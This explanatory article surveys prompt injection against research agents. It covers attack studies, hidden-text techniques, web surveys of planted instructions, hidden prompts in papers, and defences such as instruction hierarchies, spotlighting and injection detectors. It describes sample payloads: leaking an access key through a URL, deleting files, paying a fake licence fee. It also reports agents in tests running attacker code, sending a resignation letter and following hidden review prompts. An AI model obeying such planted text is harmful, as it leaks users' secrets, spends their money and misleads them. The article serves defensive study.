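# Prompt injection in research and retrieval pipelines: judging untrusted sources, protecting secrets and keeping unsupported claims out of agent decisions

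## How outside text can steer a research agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker writes text that the model will later process and that leads it to do something its developer or user never asked for. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that work in steps and can call tools such as search, page fetching or email. A research agent plans searches, reads what it finds over several rounds and writes a report with citations. Nearly everything it reads comes from strangers, some of whom have a reason to influence the result.

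Developers and researchers have pursued three remedies: making the model itself resist hostile text, limiting what outside text can cause when the model does fail, and judging sources and claims before relying on them. How much each can achieve depends on how words on a web page come to affect an agent's decisions.

### Orders and data in one stream

A language model generates its output from its context, which is all the text it has been given. A research agent's software assembles this context from the developer's instructions, the user's request, a record of earlier steps and the text of the pages the agent has fetched. The model then predicts the text that comes next. If that text has the form of a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. Because a fetched page is in the same context as the user's request, it too can affect the next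 tool call.

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3 would abandon a translation task if the passage to be translated contained an instruction to output something else. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He named it after SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a form field and a careless program pastes them into its own query. Programs can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes the data. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture.

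Programmers can eliminate SQL injection because a database engine handles commands and stored values differently, and they can enforce that difference. But David C writes that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV ordering the system to approve it, and the model may act on the line as if the recruiter had written it. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

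Developers use role markers to show a chat model where the user's words and tool output begin, and they train the model to give tool output less authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models use these markers to tell speakers apart. They trained a small classifier on a model's internal activity, using identical web text inside different markers so that the classifier could learn only the markers' effect. Then they gave the model a conversation about gardening in which all the text was marked as the user's. For passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifier assigned an average probability of 85% to the reasoning role and 2% to the user role. The style of these passages affected the model's internal activity more than the marker did, and an attacker can control the style of injected text.

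The same measure predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. They tested models from 2025, and rates for current models may differ.

### The indirect form

In Goodside's demonstration, the person typing the request also supplied the hostile text. The risk is more serious when a third party supplies it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone places instructions in outside content to make a model that reads it do something its user did not ask for. The attacker needs no access to the model or the user's account, only a place to write where the model will read.

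The researchers mainly targeted Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. A sidebar in Microsoft's browser let the assistant read whatever page the user had open, so the researchers could plant instructions in pages on their own machines without endangering the public. They also built test applications with mock search, email, an address book and a memory. In the mock email application, a message led the model to forward it to the user's contacts, as a computer worm would. In another application, the model stored part of the hostile text in its memory, where it took effect again in a later session.

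Greshake and colleagues made two observations that still matter for research agents. First, Bing Chat stopped a conversation when the user typed certain forbidden prompts, but the same prompts worked when they were inside a web page. Second, an attacker could give the model a goal and leave the details to it. In one session, the planted text told the assistant only to get the user to reveal their name without raising suspicion. The assistant asked the tester, who was posing as a journalist, about work and then about pen names, and later offered a link that would have leaked the name. The researchers reported such sessions as demonstrations and gave no success rates. They were the first to examine this kind of attack and showed that it was possible. Researchers have since found such instructions on live websites.

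### From the first search to the finished report

A research agent may run dozens or hundreds of searches, whereas a search assistant of 2023 might have read a handful of pages to answer one question. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a research agent's work into four stages.

1. **Retrieval.** The agent sends queries to a search engine and fetches some of the pages, PDFs and forum threads that come back. Third parties decide the ranking, and anyone may have written the pages.
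2. **Planning.** The agent splits the question into smaller ones and writes queries for each. It decides from what it has read whether to follow up, change direction or stop.
3. **Evidence integration.** The agent removes duplicates, weighs conflicting statements and selects the claims that will count. Most systems leave the judgement of credibility to the model.
4. **Report.** The agent writes up the selected claims with citations, and a person or another program acts on them.

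Luo and colleagues separate retrieval from integration because fetching a bad page and relying on it are different failures. An agent can fetch many unreliable pages and do no harm if it discards them at the third stage. If it doesn't, citations can make the problem worse, because a planted claim then appears with its own source among dozens of sound claims, and few readers will check that source.

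The stages also feed back into each other, because what the agent reads in one round determines what it looks for in the next. An early page can therefore influence which pages the agent later seems to find on its own. Greshake and colleagues saw a hint of this when the model sometimes ran further searches for evidence to support an injected claim, though they allowed that the user's own follow-up questions might have prompted those searches.

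*FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a planted document can steer a research agent through the agent's own searches. The planner runs a first search before it lists its sub-questions. If a planted document ranks well in that search, one of the sub-questions may adopt its framing of the topic. The query for that sub-question then resembles the planted material more closely than the user's question did. Because search engines rank pages partly by resemblance to the query, the next search returns more of the attacker's documents, and the agent compiles a whole section of the report from them.

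Pan and colleagues mixed planted pages into real search results for 25 questions. The planted pages had to outrank genuine ones before the agent would read them. With five such pages per question, 26.4% of the claims in the finished reports matched the attacker's story, weighted by how strongly each type of claim was likely to shape a reader's view. Questions that asked for a comparison of methods were least affected, at 14.2%, perhaps because the agent had to look at each candidate. The agent ran on OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, so the experiment is better evidence of how the attack works than of how often it would succeed today. A reviewer would find nothing odd in the search log, because each query follows sensibly from the page before it.

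### Three kinds of harm

The most visible harm is a hijacked action, in which the agent uses one of its tools for the attacker's purposes. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, September 2026) reports that a researcher got Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time by asking it to summarise a web page. Anthropic said the behaviour was working as designed.

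Outside text can also make an agent send private data to someone who should not have it, which security engineers call exfiltration. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to deal with the night's emails. One email comes from an attacker, and its text leads the agent to find the user's bank statements and pass them on. Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a search query or web address can carry data too, because whoever runs the server at that address can read the request. An agent that can only read the web can therefore still leak secrets.

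The third harm is a false claim that the agent adopts as a finding. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied pages that the public can write on or edit, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. They altered search results before the agent received them, so the live pages stayed unchanged. In one test, they added a 12-word sentence praising an invented restaurant in Austin, Texas, to the snippet of a Reddit thread. The agent's report then called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the thread. In tests across many topics, with 13 words added to a single page, 38–51% of the reports named whatever the attacker was promoting when the search returned the altered snippet.

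Instruction-free manipulation changes an agent's conclusions through claims or criteria alone. For example, a sentence praising a restaurant can influence the agent without containing a command, so a filter that looks for commands will miss it.

Hijacks and leaks overlap in practice because a leak usually happens through a tool call, so blocking that call prevents both. A false finding requires only the searches and page fetches that the user wanted anyway, so an agent can still recommend the wrong product after a company removes its access to email, private files and code execution.

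### Text that people cannot see

Attackers often prefer text that a page's human visitors will not notice. This is possible because people and agents usually receive different versions of the page. A person sees the page after the browser has applied its styling, while an agent commonly receives the output of a text extractor, a program that takes the words from the page's source code and ignores how they would look.

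Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested the difference in September 2026 and published the result in October. He put up a fake council page about bin collections, with an annual charge of £52 and collections on Tuesdays or Thursdays depending on the district. The page also carried six instructions for AI readers. They called for the reader to write a file, run a command, create a task, email his configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and report that the subscription was free. Each sat in a different place:

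- a comment in the page's source code
- a block that the styling tells browsers not to display
- white text on a white background
- the alternative text of an image, which describes the picture for people who cannot see it
- an element one pixel in size
- a visible note addressed to AI assistants

Four of the six instructions reached the model. The extractor dropped the source-code comment and the image description because neither counts as page text. It kept the visible note and three instructions that no human visitor would have seen: the undisplayed block, the white text and the one-pixel element. Those three came through as ordinary words alongside the collection days.

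Saxton then asked about the bins from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could write files, run commands, create tasks and send email. Each time, the model gave the right charge and the right days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text, and did not act on them. He checked afterwards for new files, tasks, sent mail and extra agents and found none. He does not rely on that outcome, since the next page will use different wording, and "a refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control". His test shows how invisible text gets in, but one page on one home system cannot show how often models resist it.

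Whether a hiding place works depends on how the page's content reaches the model. The source-code comment failed in Saxton's test, but Greshake and colleagues had used one against Bing Chat, whose sidebar passed comments to the model. A PDF can also hide text, in a machine-readable layer that differs from what appears on the page. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) used that layer to add a sixth problem to an algebra quiz that printed only five. He asked Claude and OpenAI's Codex for a worked answer sheet. Both noted that the extra problem was missing from the printed page but solved it anyway. They ignored other hidden requests in the same file, including one to identify themselves.

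Howard ran each assistant once on each version of the quiz, so his result is an anecdote, though a careful one. It is interesting because the assistants refused the odd requests but accepted the sixth problem as an addition to the assignment, since it was harmless and looked like part of the job.

A website can also send an agent a different page from the one a person sees. Saxton (2026) found in *The limits of Claude's web access* that CNN's server refused requests from Claude and returned a normal page to an ordinary request. CNN was only keeping a bot out, but a hostile site could use the same ability to show planted text to agents and a clean page to any person who checks the citation. Search-engine spammers have long done this to search crawlers, a practice called cloaking, but Luo and colleagues found no study of it among the 34 works on research and search agents that they reviewed.

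### Who can plant the text

How far these attacks can go depends on the attacker's position, which Luo and colleagues divide into seven levels, from C0 to C6.

| Level | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing; there is no attacker | The agent invents a reference |
| C1 | Publish pages of their own | A site written to rank well for a topic |
| C2 | Edit pages that belong to others | A forum comment or an encyclopedia edit |
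| C3 | Insert entries into search results | An advertisement or a malicious search tool |
| C4 | Submit requests to the agent | A user who disguises a harmful request as research |
| C5 | Observe the agent's queries or traffic | A search provider or someone watching the network |
| C6 | Control a supplier | A search service, a page-fetching service or a tool server |

The levels do not consistently increase in strength, although Luo and colleagues present them as running from weakest to strongest. An observer at C5 cannot plant text, and matters only because an agent's queries may reveal what its user knows. The attacker at C4 is the user, whose misuse of an agent is a separate problem from outside text. Only C1, C2, C3 and C6 are relevant to planted text.

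The step from C1 to C2 is larger than it looks, because a new website has to compete for a place in the search results, whereas a comment on a popular thread benefits from the thread's ranking and whatever trust readers place in it. Posting the comment only requires opening an account. The attack that Zhang and colleagues tested works at this level, and their attacker doesn't know the user's question, the agent's queries or the model behind the agent. In the most extreme case, a dishonest search supplier could decide everything the agent reads, but none of the 34 works examined that case.

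### An example: choosing a compression library

Suppose a company wants to shrink its service's log files and asks a research agent to recommend a data-compression library. The agent can search the web, fetch pages and read the team's internal notes, which describe the company's servers and accidentally include an access key to its storage. An engineer will install whatever library the agent's report recommends. The agent finds three sources in its searches.

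The first, *lzbench*, is a real and sound benchmark. This open-source program runs many compression libraries on the same input and checks that each restores the original file. Its published results include the program version, compiler, processor and clock speed, operating system and set of test files, so anyone with similar equipment can repeat them.

The second source is a hypothetical web page that compares compression libraries. Its visible text is ordinary, but it also contains instructions, in white text on a white background, for AI readers to find the access key in the notes and fetch a web address that includes the key. The page's author needs only level C1.

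The third, also invented, is a forum post in which someone calls a little-known library "40% faster". The post doesn't specify the rival library, test files, settings or machine. Settings alone can make a much larger difference. In the *lzbench* results, the widely used library zstd compresses the same files at anything from about 2 to 573 megabytes per second, depending on the compression level. The agent cannot tell from the text whether the post comes from a promoter working at level C2 or an enthusiast who believes the claim. If the agent reads the post early, it may spend its next round searching for the library by name and find mostly pages by people who want to promote it.

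In a good run, the agent bases its recommendation on the benchmark, leaves the key in the notes, and makes sure the engineer knows that nobody has shown a test that supports the 40% figure.

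## What has been found planted on real pages and in papers

In 2026 several teams searched live websites for instructions aimed at AI systems and found thousands. Most were crude attempts to annoy, block or detect those systems. Fewer promoted a business, and very few tried to take money or secrets.

### Searching billions of pages

These searches start with telltale phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Security writers quote the same phrases when they explain the attack, so a simple search mostly finds articles about prompt injection. Google described this problem in *AI threats in the wild*, an April 2026 post about its search of Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2–3 billion web pages each month. Google's researchers first collected pages containing the phrases, then had the company's Gemini model judge whether each passage belonged to the page's subject.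 People reviewed the results.

The researchers repeated the search on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. They did not publish the number of cases in either month, so the increase could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Most of the injections' authors seemed to be individuals running experiments or pranks. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods of data theft that security researchers had published in 2025.

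Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Two reviewers sorted the 27,860 matches and kept 12,075 as real instructions to AI systems. These appeared on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000. Adding results from Censys and Shodan, two services that find servers by scanning internet addresses, brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts.

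An agent that chose pages at random would rarely encounter a planted prompt injection. But the rate was higher on shopping, job-listing and web-hosting sites, even among fairly popular ones, so an agent that compares products may encounter more injections than the average suggests.

Site operators wrote 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample. Another 18% were in material that sites host for others, such as job advertisements, and 220 instructions, or 2%, were in comments and forum posts. Few people seem to put explicit instructions in comments, but the practice may be more common on social media, most of which Common Crawl leaves out.

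About 87% of the instructions were invisible to human visitors. Half were in HTTP headers, which are metadata that a server sends with a page. Browsers don't display headers and text extractors usually drop them, so many of these instructions would never reach a research agent. But plain visible text was the most common form, at 38%, in monitoring data from Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Its March 2026 report, *Fooling AI Agents*, does not list headers among the delivery methods, which may explain part of the difference.

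Many of the instructions are old. Of the pages that Khodayari and colleagues identified, 8,620 had year-old copies in the Internet Archive, and 66% of those copies already contained an instruction. The wording is repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the instructions.

### Pranks, barriers and promotion

Khodayari and colleagues also sorted the instructions by aim. Some have more than one, so the rows below add up to more than 15,387.

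| Aim | Instructions | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems | 8,894 | 1,864 | Output random numbers or endless nonsense |
| Protect personal or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not use this page |
| Expose bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Promote something | 1,521 | 139 | Recommend a product or cite this page |
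| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal secrets or the developer's instructions |

Much of the first row looks like mischief or protest. Unit 42 found a page with an instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times, and Google found one that directed AI readers to a second page that never finishes loading. But the same row includes 157 attempts to make an agent run a command, and some of those commands would delete files or databases.

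An instruction to an AI reader can also be well meant. Google found website owners who wanted AI summaries of their pages to include useful context. Unit 42 opens its report by asking AI agents to treat its examples as educational. A filter that looks for text addressed to AI agents would flag that request too.

Promotion accounts for about a tenth of the instructions. Some of it now targets an assistant's memory, which carries facts and preferences from one conversation to the next. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Each button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled prompt, which tells it to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. In links seen in email traffic over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law.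 All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools generate the buttons, so adding one takes no special skill.

The request arrives as if the user had typed it, so a model that ignores every instruction it finds on web pages could still accept this one. A research agent with such a memory might then favour the company in later work, and the pages it read would not show why. Microsoft says the agent might also trust comments on the company's website, which anyone can write. The prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the buttons or how many assistants stored the request.

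### Fraud and theft

In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve the ad. The scammer hid them in different ways so that some might get through if a filter caught the others. Unit 42 knows of no case where such an attack has fooled an ad-checking system.

Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, an April 2026 report from the security company Forcepoint, analysed ten instructions from live sites:

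- Two were meant to obtain money, one through a $5,000 PayPal transfer and the other through a donation link.
- One asked for an API key, which is a password that programs use.
- One directed the agent to a website's administration page.
- One contained a command to delete files.
- Two promoted a website or its author.
- Two were meant to make an AI system refuse to answer.
- One seemed to be a test of which systems would obey.

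Sewani describes these as weapons in active use but gives no case of an agent obeying one. At least one may be a harmless puzzle, because the page that requested the API key also gave an order not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the secret players hunt for in hacking contests.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) noted that neither Google nor Forcepoint had found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Three months later, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) described something closer to such a campaign. Someone had published fake documentation for a Python library and filled it with search keywords, so that an agent looking for help with an installation error might find it. The page presented a $3 developer licence as the fix. The fraudster repeated this claim in off-screen text and in the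 structured data that websites provide for search engines. Ten code repositories under one GitHub account link to similar sites.

Unit 42's report also includes one of those sites and the site with the $5,000 request that Sewani found, so adding the companies' findings together would count some sites twice.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 different models in a sandbox where no real money was at risk. Four models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human visitors to the page also see the fee and the payment buttons, so these models may have responded to the visible content, as a person might, rather than to the hidden text. Zscaler did not report a test with the hidden text removed, which would have distinguished between these explanations.

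The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to present the fake site as the official one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when Zscaler also gave them the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone.

Data theft was the least common aim. Khodayari and colleagues classified 13 instructions this way, of which nine were meant to extract the developer's instructions and four to extract other secrets. Google's published example came from a website author running an experiment.

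### Hidden prompts in academic papers

In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions for AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a server where scientists post papers, often before peer review. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, confirmed the report and found 18 such papers, one more than *Nikkei Asia* had. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three outlined the whole review, including the trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin found none on four other preprint servers but regards 18 as a minimum, because authors could hide a prompt in the copy they submit and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

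Some people defended the prompts as traps for reviewers who let AI do their work. Lin rejects this defence because a trap could use a neutral instruction, whereas all of these prompts favoured the author. In a November 2025 interview in Philosophy News, an author who had planted a prompt said they would now choose a neutral one, but pointed out that a reviewer who noticed an odd request could easily get round it.

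The prompts probably achieved little. Collu and colleagues (2025) tested one in *Publish to Perish*, and the model overlooked the request to leave out negatives. Its review was positive, but so was the one it wrote without the prompt. Lin found that hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. But Lin also cites an earlier experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

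Publishers and conferences had different rules about AI in peer review, and some tightened them. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) forbids authors from planting such prompts and can reject their papers if they do, according to the blog post *Prompt Injection in Peer Review*.

ICML's organisers then planted hidden text of their own, to catch reviewers for the 2026 conference who had agreed not to use language models but used them anyway (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). For each paper, they picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added hidden text to the PDF instructing a language model to include both in its review. The chance of picking any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a review that contained both had almost certainly come from a model that had been given the PDF. After checking each case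 by hand, the organisers found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had broken their agreement. They rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were among those 506.

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also planted hidden prompts in 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sören Auer, a computer scientist, found one when he converted a PDF to a Word document. He thought the paper's authors had planted it and rejected the paper, but reversed his decision after finding hidden prompts in a second paper. Auer objects that such traps treat reviewers as suspects, while Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, says researchers there overwhelmingly supported it. A research agent could make Auer's mistake too, because it cannot tell from hidden text in a PDF who put it there.

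### How often models obey

The web surveys counted instructions, but nobody knows how many agents have read or obeyed them. In a laboratory test, Khodayari and colleagues selected 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest for plain text, at 3.9%, probably because plain text lacks the markup that shows a passage was hidden. Small models reached 8% on plain text, while closed-source models such as OpenAI's GPT series obeyed in 5 of 800 runs across all formats.

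These figures may understate the risk. Plain text leaves out headers, so the models may never have seen some of the instructions in that format. When the researchers supplied the raw page instead, about a quarter of the runs failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway.

The ICML organisers got a very different result in their tests before the submission deadline, when most models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time. The 795 reviews show that assistants also followed it in ordinary use. The most likely reason is that two extra phrases fit easily into a review, whereas an order to print random numbers conflicts with the task of summarising a page. Similarly, Howard's assistants solved a hidden algebra problem but ignored stranger requests. The crude orders now on the web are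 therefore a poor guide to what a more careful attacker could achieve.

The surveys' results also depend on the phrases they search for. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the instructions were orders for the model to abandon its task, but they had mostly searched for such orders. Their method would miss instructions inside images, instructions that websites show only to AI agents, and many instructions written in languages other than English.

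It would also miss manipulation that contains no instruction, and none of these surveys estimates how common such manipulation is. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of research on AI reviewing, describes experiments in which rewording a paper's abstract without changing its meaning raised the scores AI reviewers gave.

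## The case for training models to resist and screening what they read

Current models ignore most of the crude instructions on the web, and the companies that build them attribute much of this to training. Attackers who target ChatGPT usually want it to pass private information from a conversation to a third party, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). In most of the cases the company knows of, the attack fails because safety training leads the agent to refuse.

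Supporters of this approach argue that a research agent is useful because it can read pages that nobody has vetted, such as a forum thread about a bug that the official documentation leaves out. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it similarly said that an agent has to browse websites and act for its user to be useful, and that every page it visits is a possible route for an attack. On this view, the model should learn to tell its user's instructions from those on a page, much as an assistant who opens the post doesn't obey every letter. Screening software should then catch most of the attacks that would still get past the model.

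Neither company promises complete protection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

### Ranking instructions by who gave them

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) introduced the main training method in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They argued that models were vulnerable because they often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. They wanted models to follow a lower-priority instruction only if it was consistent with the higher-priority ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should agree to speak Spanish but not to sell a car for a dollar. For web pages, the researchers simplified this by training the model to ignore every instruction it found while browsing.

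Researchers took examples of a model browsing the web and had a second model insert instructions into the search results. They then trained the first model to give the answer it would have given without the insertion. They trained the second model by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), rewarding it for confusing the first.

OpenAI still uses the hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give its current order as system, developer, user, tool. The system message comes from the company that provides the model, and web pages arrive as tool output, at the bottom. The rule works by elimination. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set that the instructions of role i allow. Working down from the top role:

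Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Suppose the system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN, the user asks for an answer in Spanish, and a web page contains a request for the PIN. The system message rules out every response that contains the PIN, and the user's request rules out every response that isn't in Spanish. None of the remaining responses can fulfill the web page's request, so the model ignores it.

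Taken literally, this rule lets a model follow a page's instructions unless someone higher in the hierarchy has forbidden them. It would allow the extra algebra problem in Howard's quiz and the two phrases that ICML's organisers planted in papers. Developers who rely on the hierarchy may therefore need to state limits that seem too obvious to mention, such as never putting text from the team's notes into a web address.

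Guo and colleagues train a model on conflicting instructions that become harder to handle as the model improves. Each task has a high-priority instruction, a gap for a conflicting message, and a short program that checks the response. An attacker model with no safety training writes a message for the gap, tries it on the model in training, and revises it based on the result. After a limited number of tries, the attacker's final message becomes the training example. Because a program grades the response, the model can't earn reward by persuading a lenient judge.

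The model could still earn reward by refusing anything that looked suspicious. To prevent this, the researchers included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure. When they left those tasks out, the model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95% to 83%, and its helpfulness score fell from 77% to 61%. Even with the full training, the model's responses beat those of an older OpenAI model less often, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

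The hierarchy also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training gives text with a privileged label more influence. If software mistakenly puts a stranger's words under that label, the training helps the attacker. Even correct labels may not be enough, since Ye and colleagues found that writing style could outweigh them inside the model.

### Marking and separating outside text

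An older approach makes outside text look different from instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions for developers who can change the prompt but not the model. In each, the developer tells the model how to recognise the outside text and never to obey it.

- *Delimiting* puts a symbol before and after the text. It is easy to do, but an attacker who learns the symbol can add a false ending and continue outside it.
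- *Datamarking* replaces every space in the text with an unusual character, so that the mark runs all the way through.
- *Encoding* converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The model decodes it while doing the task.

Hines and colleagues recommended using at least datamarking, which did not reduce performance on the language tasks they tried. Encoding stopped more attacks, but GPT-3.5 made so many mistakes with encoded text that they recommended encoding only for the most capable models, which at the time meant GPT-4.

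Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, was originally thought to work by showing the model where the text came from. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a different explanation. Its researchers inserted a marker every eight characters in the sender, subject and body of emails. They thought this helped mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger an injection, which made the model less likely to read them as orders. They expected it to do poorly against attacks in some languages. If they are right, spotlighting works mainly by disrupting certain wordings and does little to help the model tell where text came from.

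*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) aims for a separation that attackers cannot fake. It compares prompt injection to a trick with early payphones. The phone network used a 2600 Hz tone on the voice line to signal that a caller had hung up, so people could make free calls by playing the tone into the handset. Engineers eventually fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel.

In StruQ, the developer likewise submits the instruction and the data separately. A program deletes anything in the data that imitates the system's reserved separators, then joins the two parts with real ones. The researchers trained the model on examples with an extra instruction in the data, teaching it to follow only the developer's instruction. This stopped nearly all handwritten attacks, but attacks worded by automated search still succeeded more than half the time.

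In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) traced this weakness to StruQ's training objective. StruQ minimises −log p(y₁ | x), which makes the proper answer, y₁, more likely when the input, x, contains an injection. Because a language model has many other possible responses, y₁ can become more likely without the hijacked answer, y₂, becoming less likely. SecAlign therefore trains the model on both answers to prefer y₁ to y₂. This reduced the success rate of the strongest attack tested to 8% on one small model.

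StruQ and SecAlign are now mostly of historical interest, though the SecAlign team used an improved version of its method in a larger open model. Researchers have continued to look for stronger separators. For example, *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) describes a method that adds the priority signal to the model's internal activity as well as to its input.

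### Training against automated attackers

OpenAI and Anthropic now train their agents on attacks that resemble real tasks. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker against the agent in its Atlas web browser. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs a copy of the agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and may repeat the process several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI hides the agent's full reasoning from outsiders, which gives its attacker an advantage over outside attackers.

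In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on successful attacks like this one and had released one such version to all Atlas users by December 2025. It also uses records of these attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model.

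Anthropic places injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising and refusing them, even when they seem urgent or official. It also employs human testers because, in its experience, they consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan.

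An automated attacker can produce thousands of successful attacks that exploit only a few different weaknesses. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology compared two attack tools in a study described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026). One tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each set and tried three new attacks on 40 tasks chosen for their known weaknesses. In the worst case, attackers hijacked 19 tasks after training on the larger set and 11 after training on the smaller one. Forty tasks is a small sample, but training on the larger set also gave the weaker defence in three of the four versions of the experiment.

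The researchers think the tools had found a few tricks and kept rewording them. Both tools checked for variety by measuring differences in wording, but an attacker can pass such a check just by changing capital letters. The team's own system, *PIPETTE* (2026), gives the attacker an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique that earlier ones did not. According to *AutoPI* (2026), Google DeepMind also rewards its attacker for fundamentally different techniques, and OpenAI requires its attacker not to settle into a single style. The number of attacks a company has trained against is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the company also says how many techniques those attacks cover.

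### Screens that look for injections

A screen is separate software that inspects text before the model reads it, or the agent's behaviour afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic both use screens, and OpenAI can update its monitors quickly when it discovers a new attack. The simplest screens are classifiers trained on examples of hostile and clean text to tell the two apart. Researchers have also developed two less obvious designs.

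Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, detect injections with a model that is deliberately easy to hijack. They give it a suspect text and tell it to ignore the text and repeat a random secret key. If the model doesn't return the key, something in the text has probably diverted it. Earlier researchers had tried this with ordinary models, which sometimes resisted the injection, returned the key and so missed the attack. Liu and colleagues made the detector more vulnerable by alternating between rewriting injections to evade it while still fooling the main model, and retraining it to catch them.

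The resulting detector missed at most 7% of existing attacks and raised almost no false alarms. It was less effective when the injected task was the same as the user's. That weakness matters for research agents, because someone who plants praise for a compression library is targeting agents that users have already asked to recommend one.

*MELON*'s designers look at what the agent does. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, reasoned that a hijacked agent's next action depends on the page it has read and hardly at all on the user's request. They test for this at each step:

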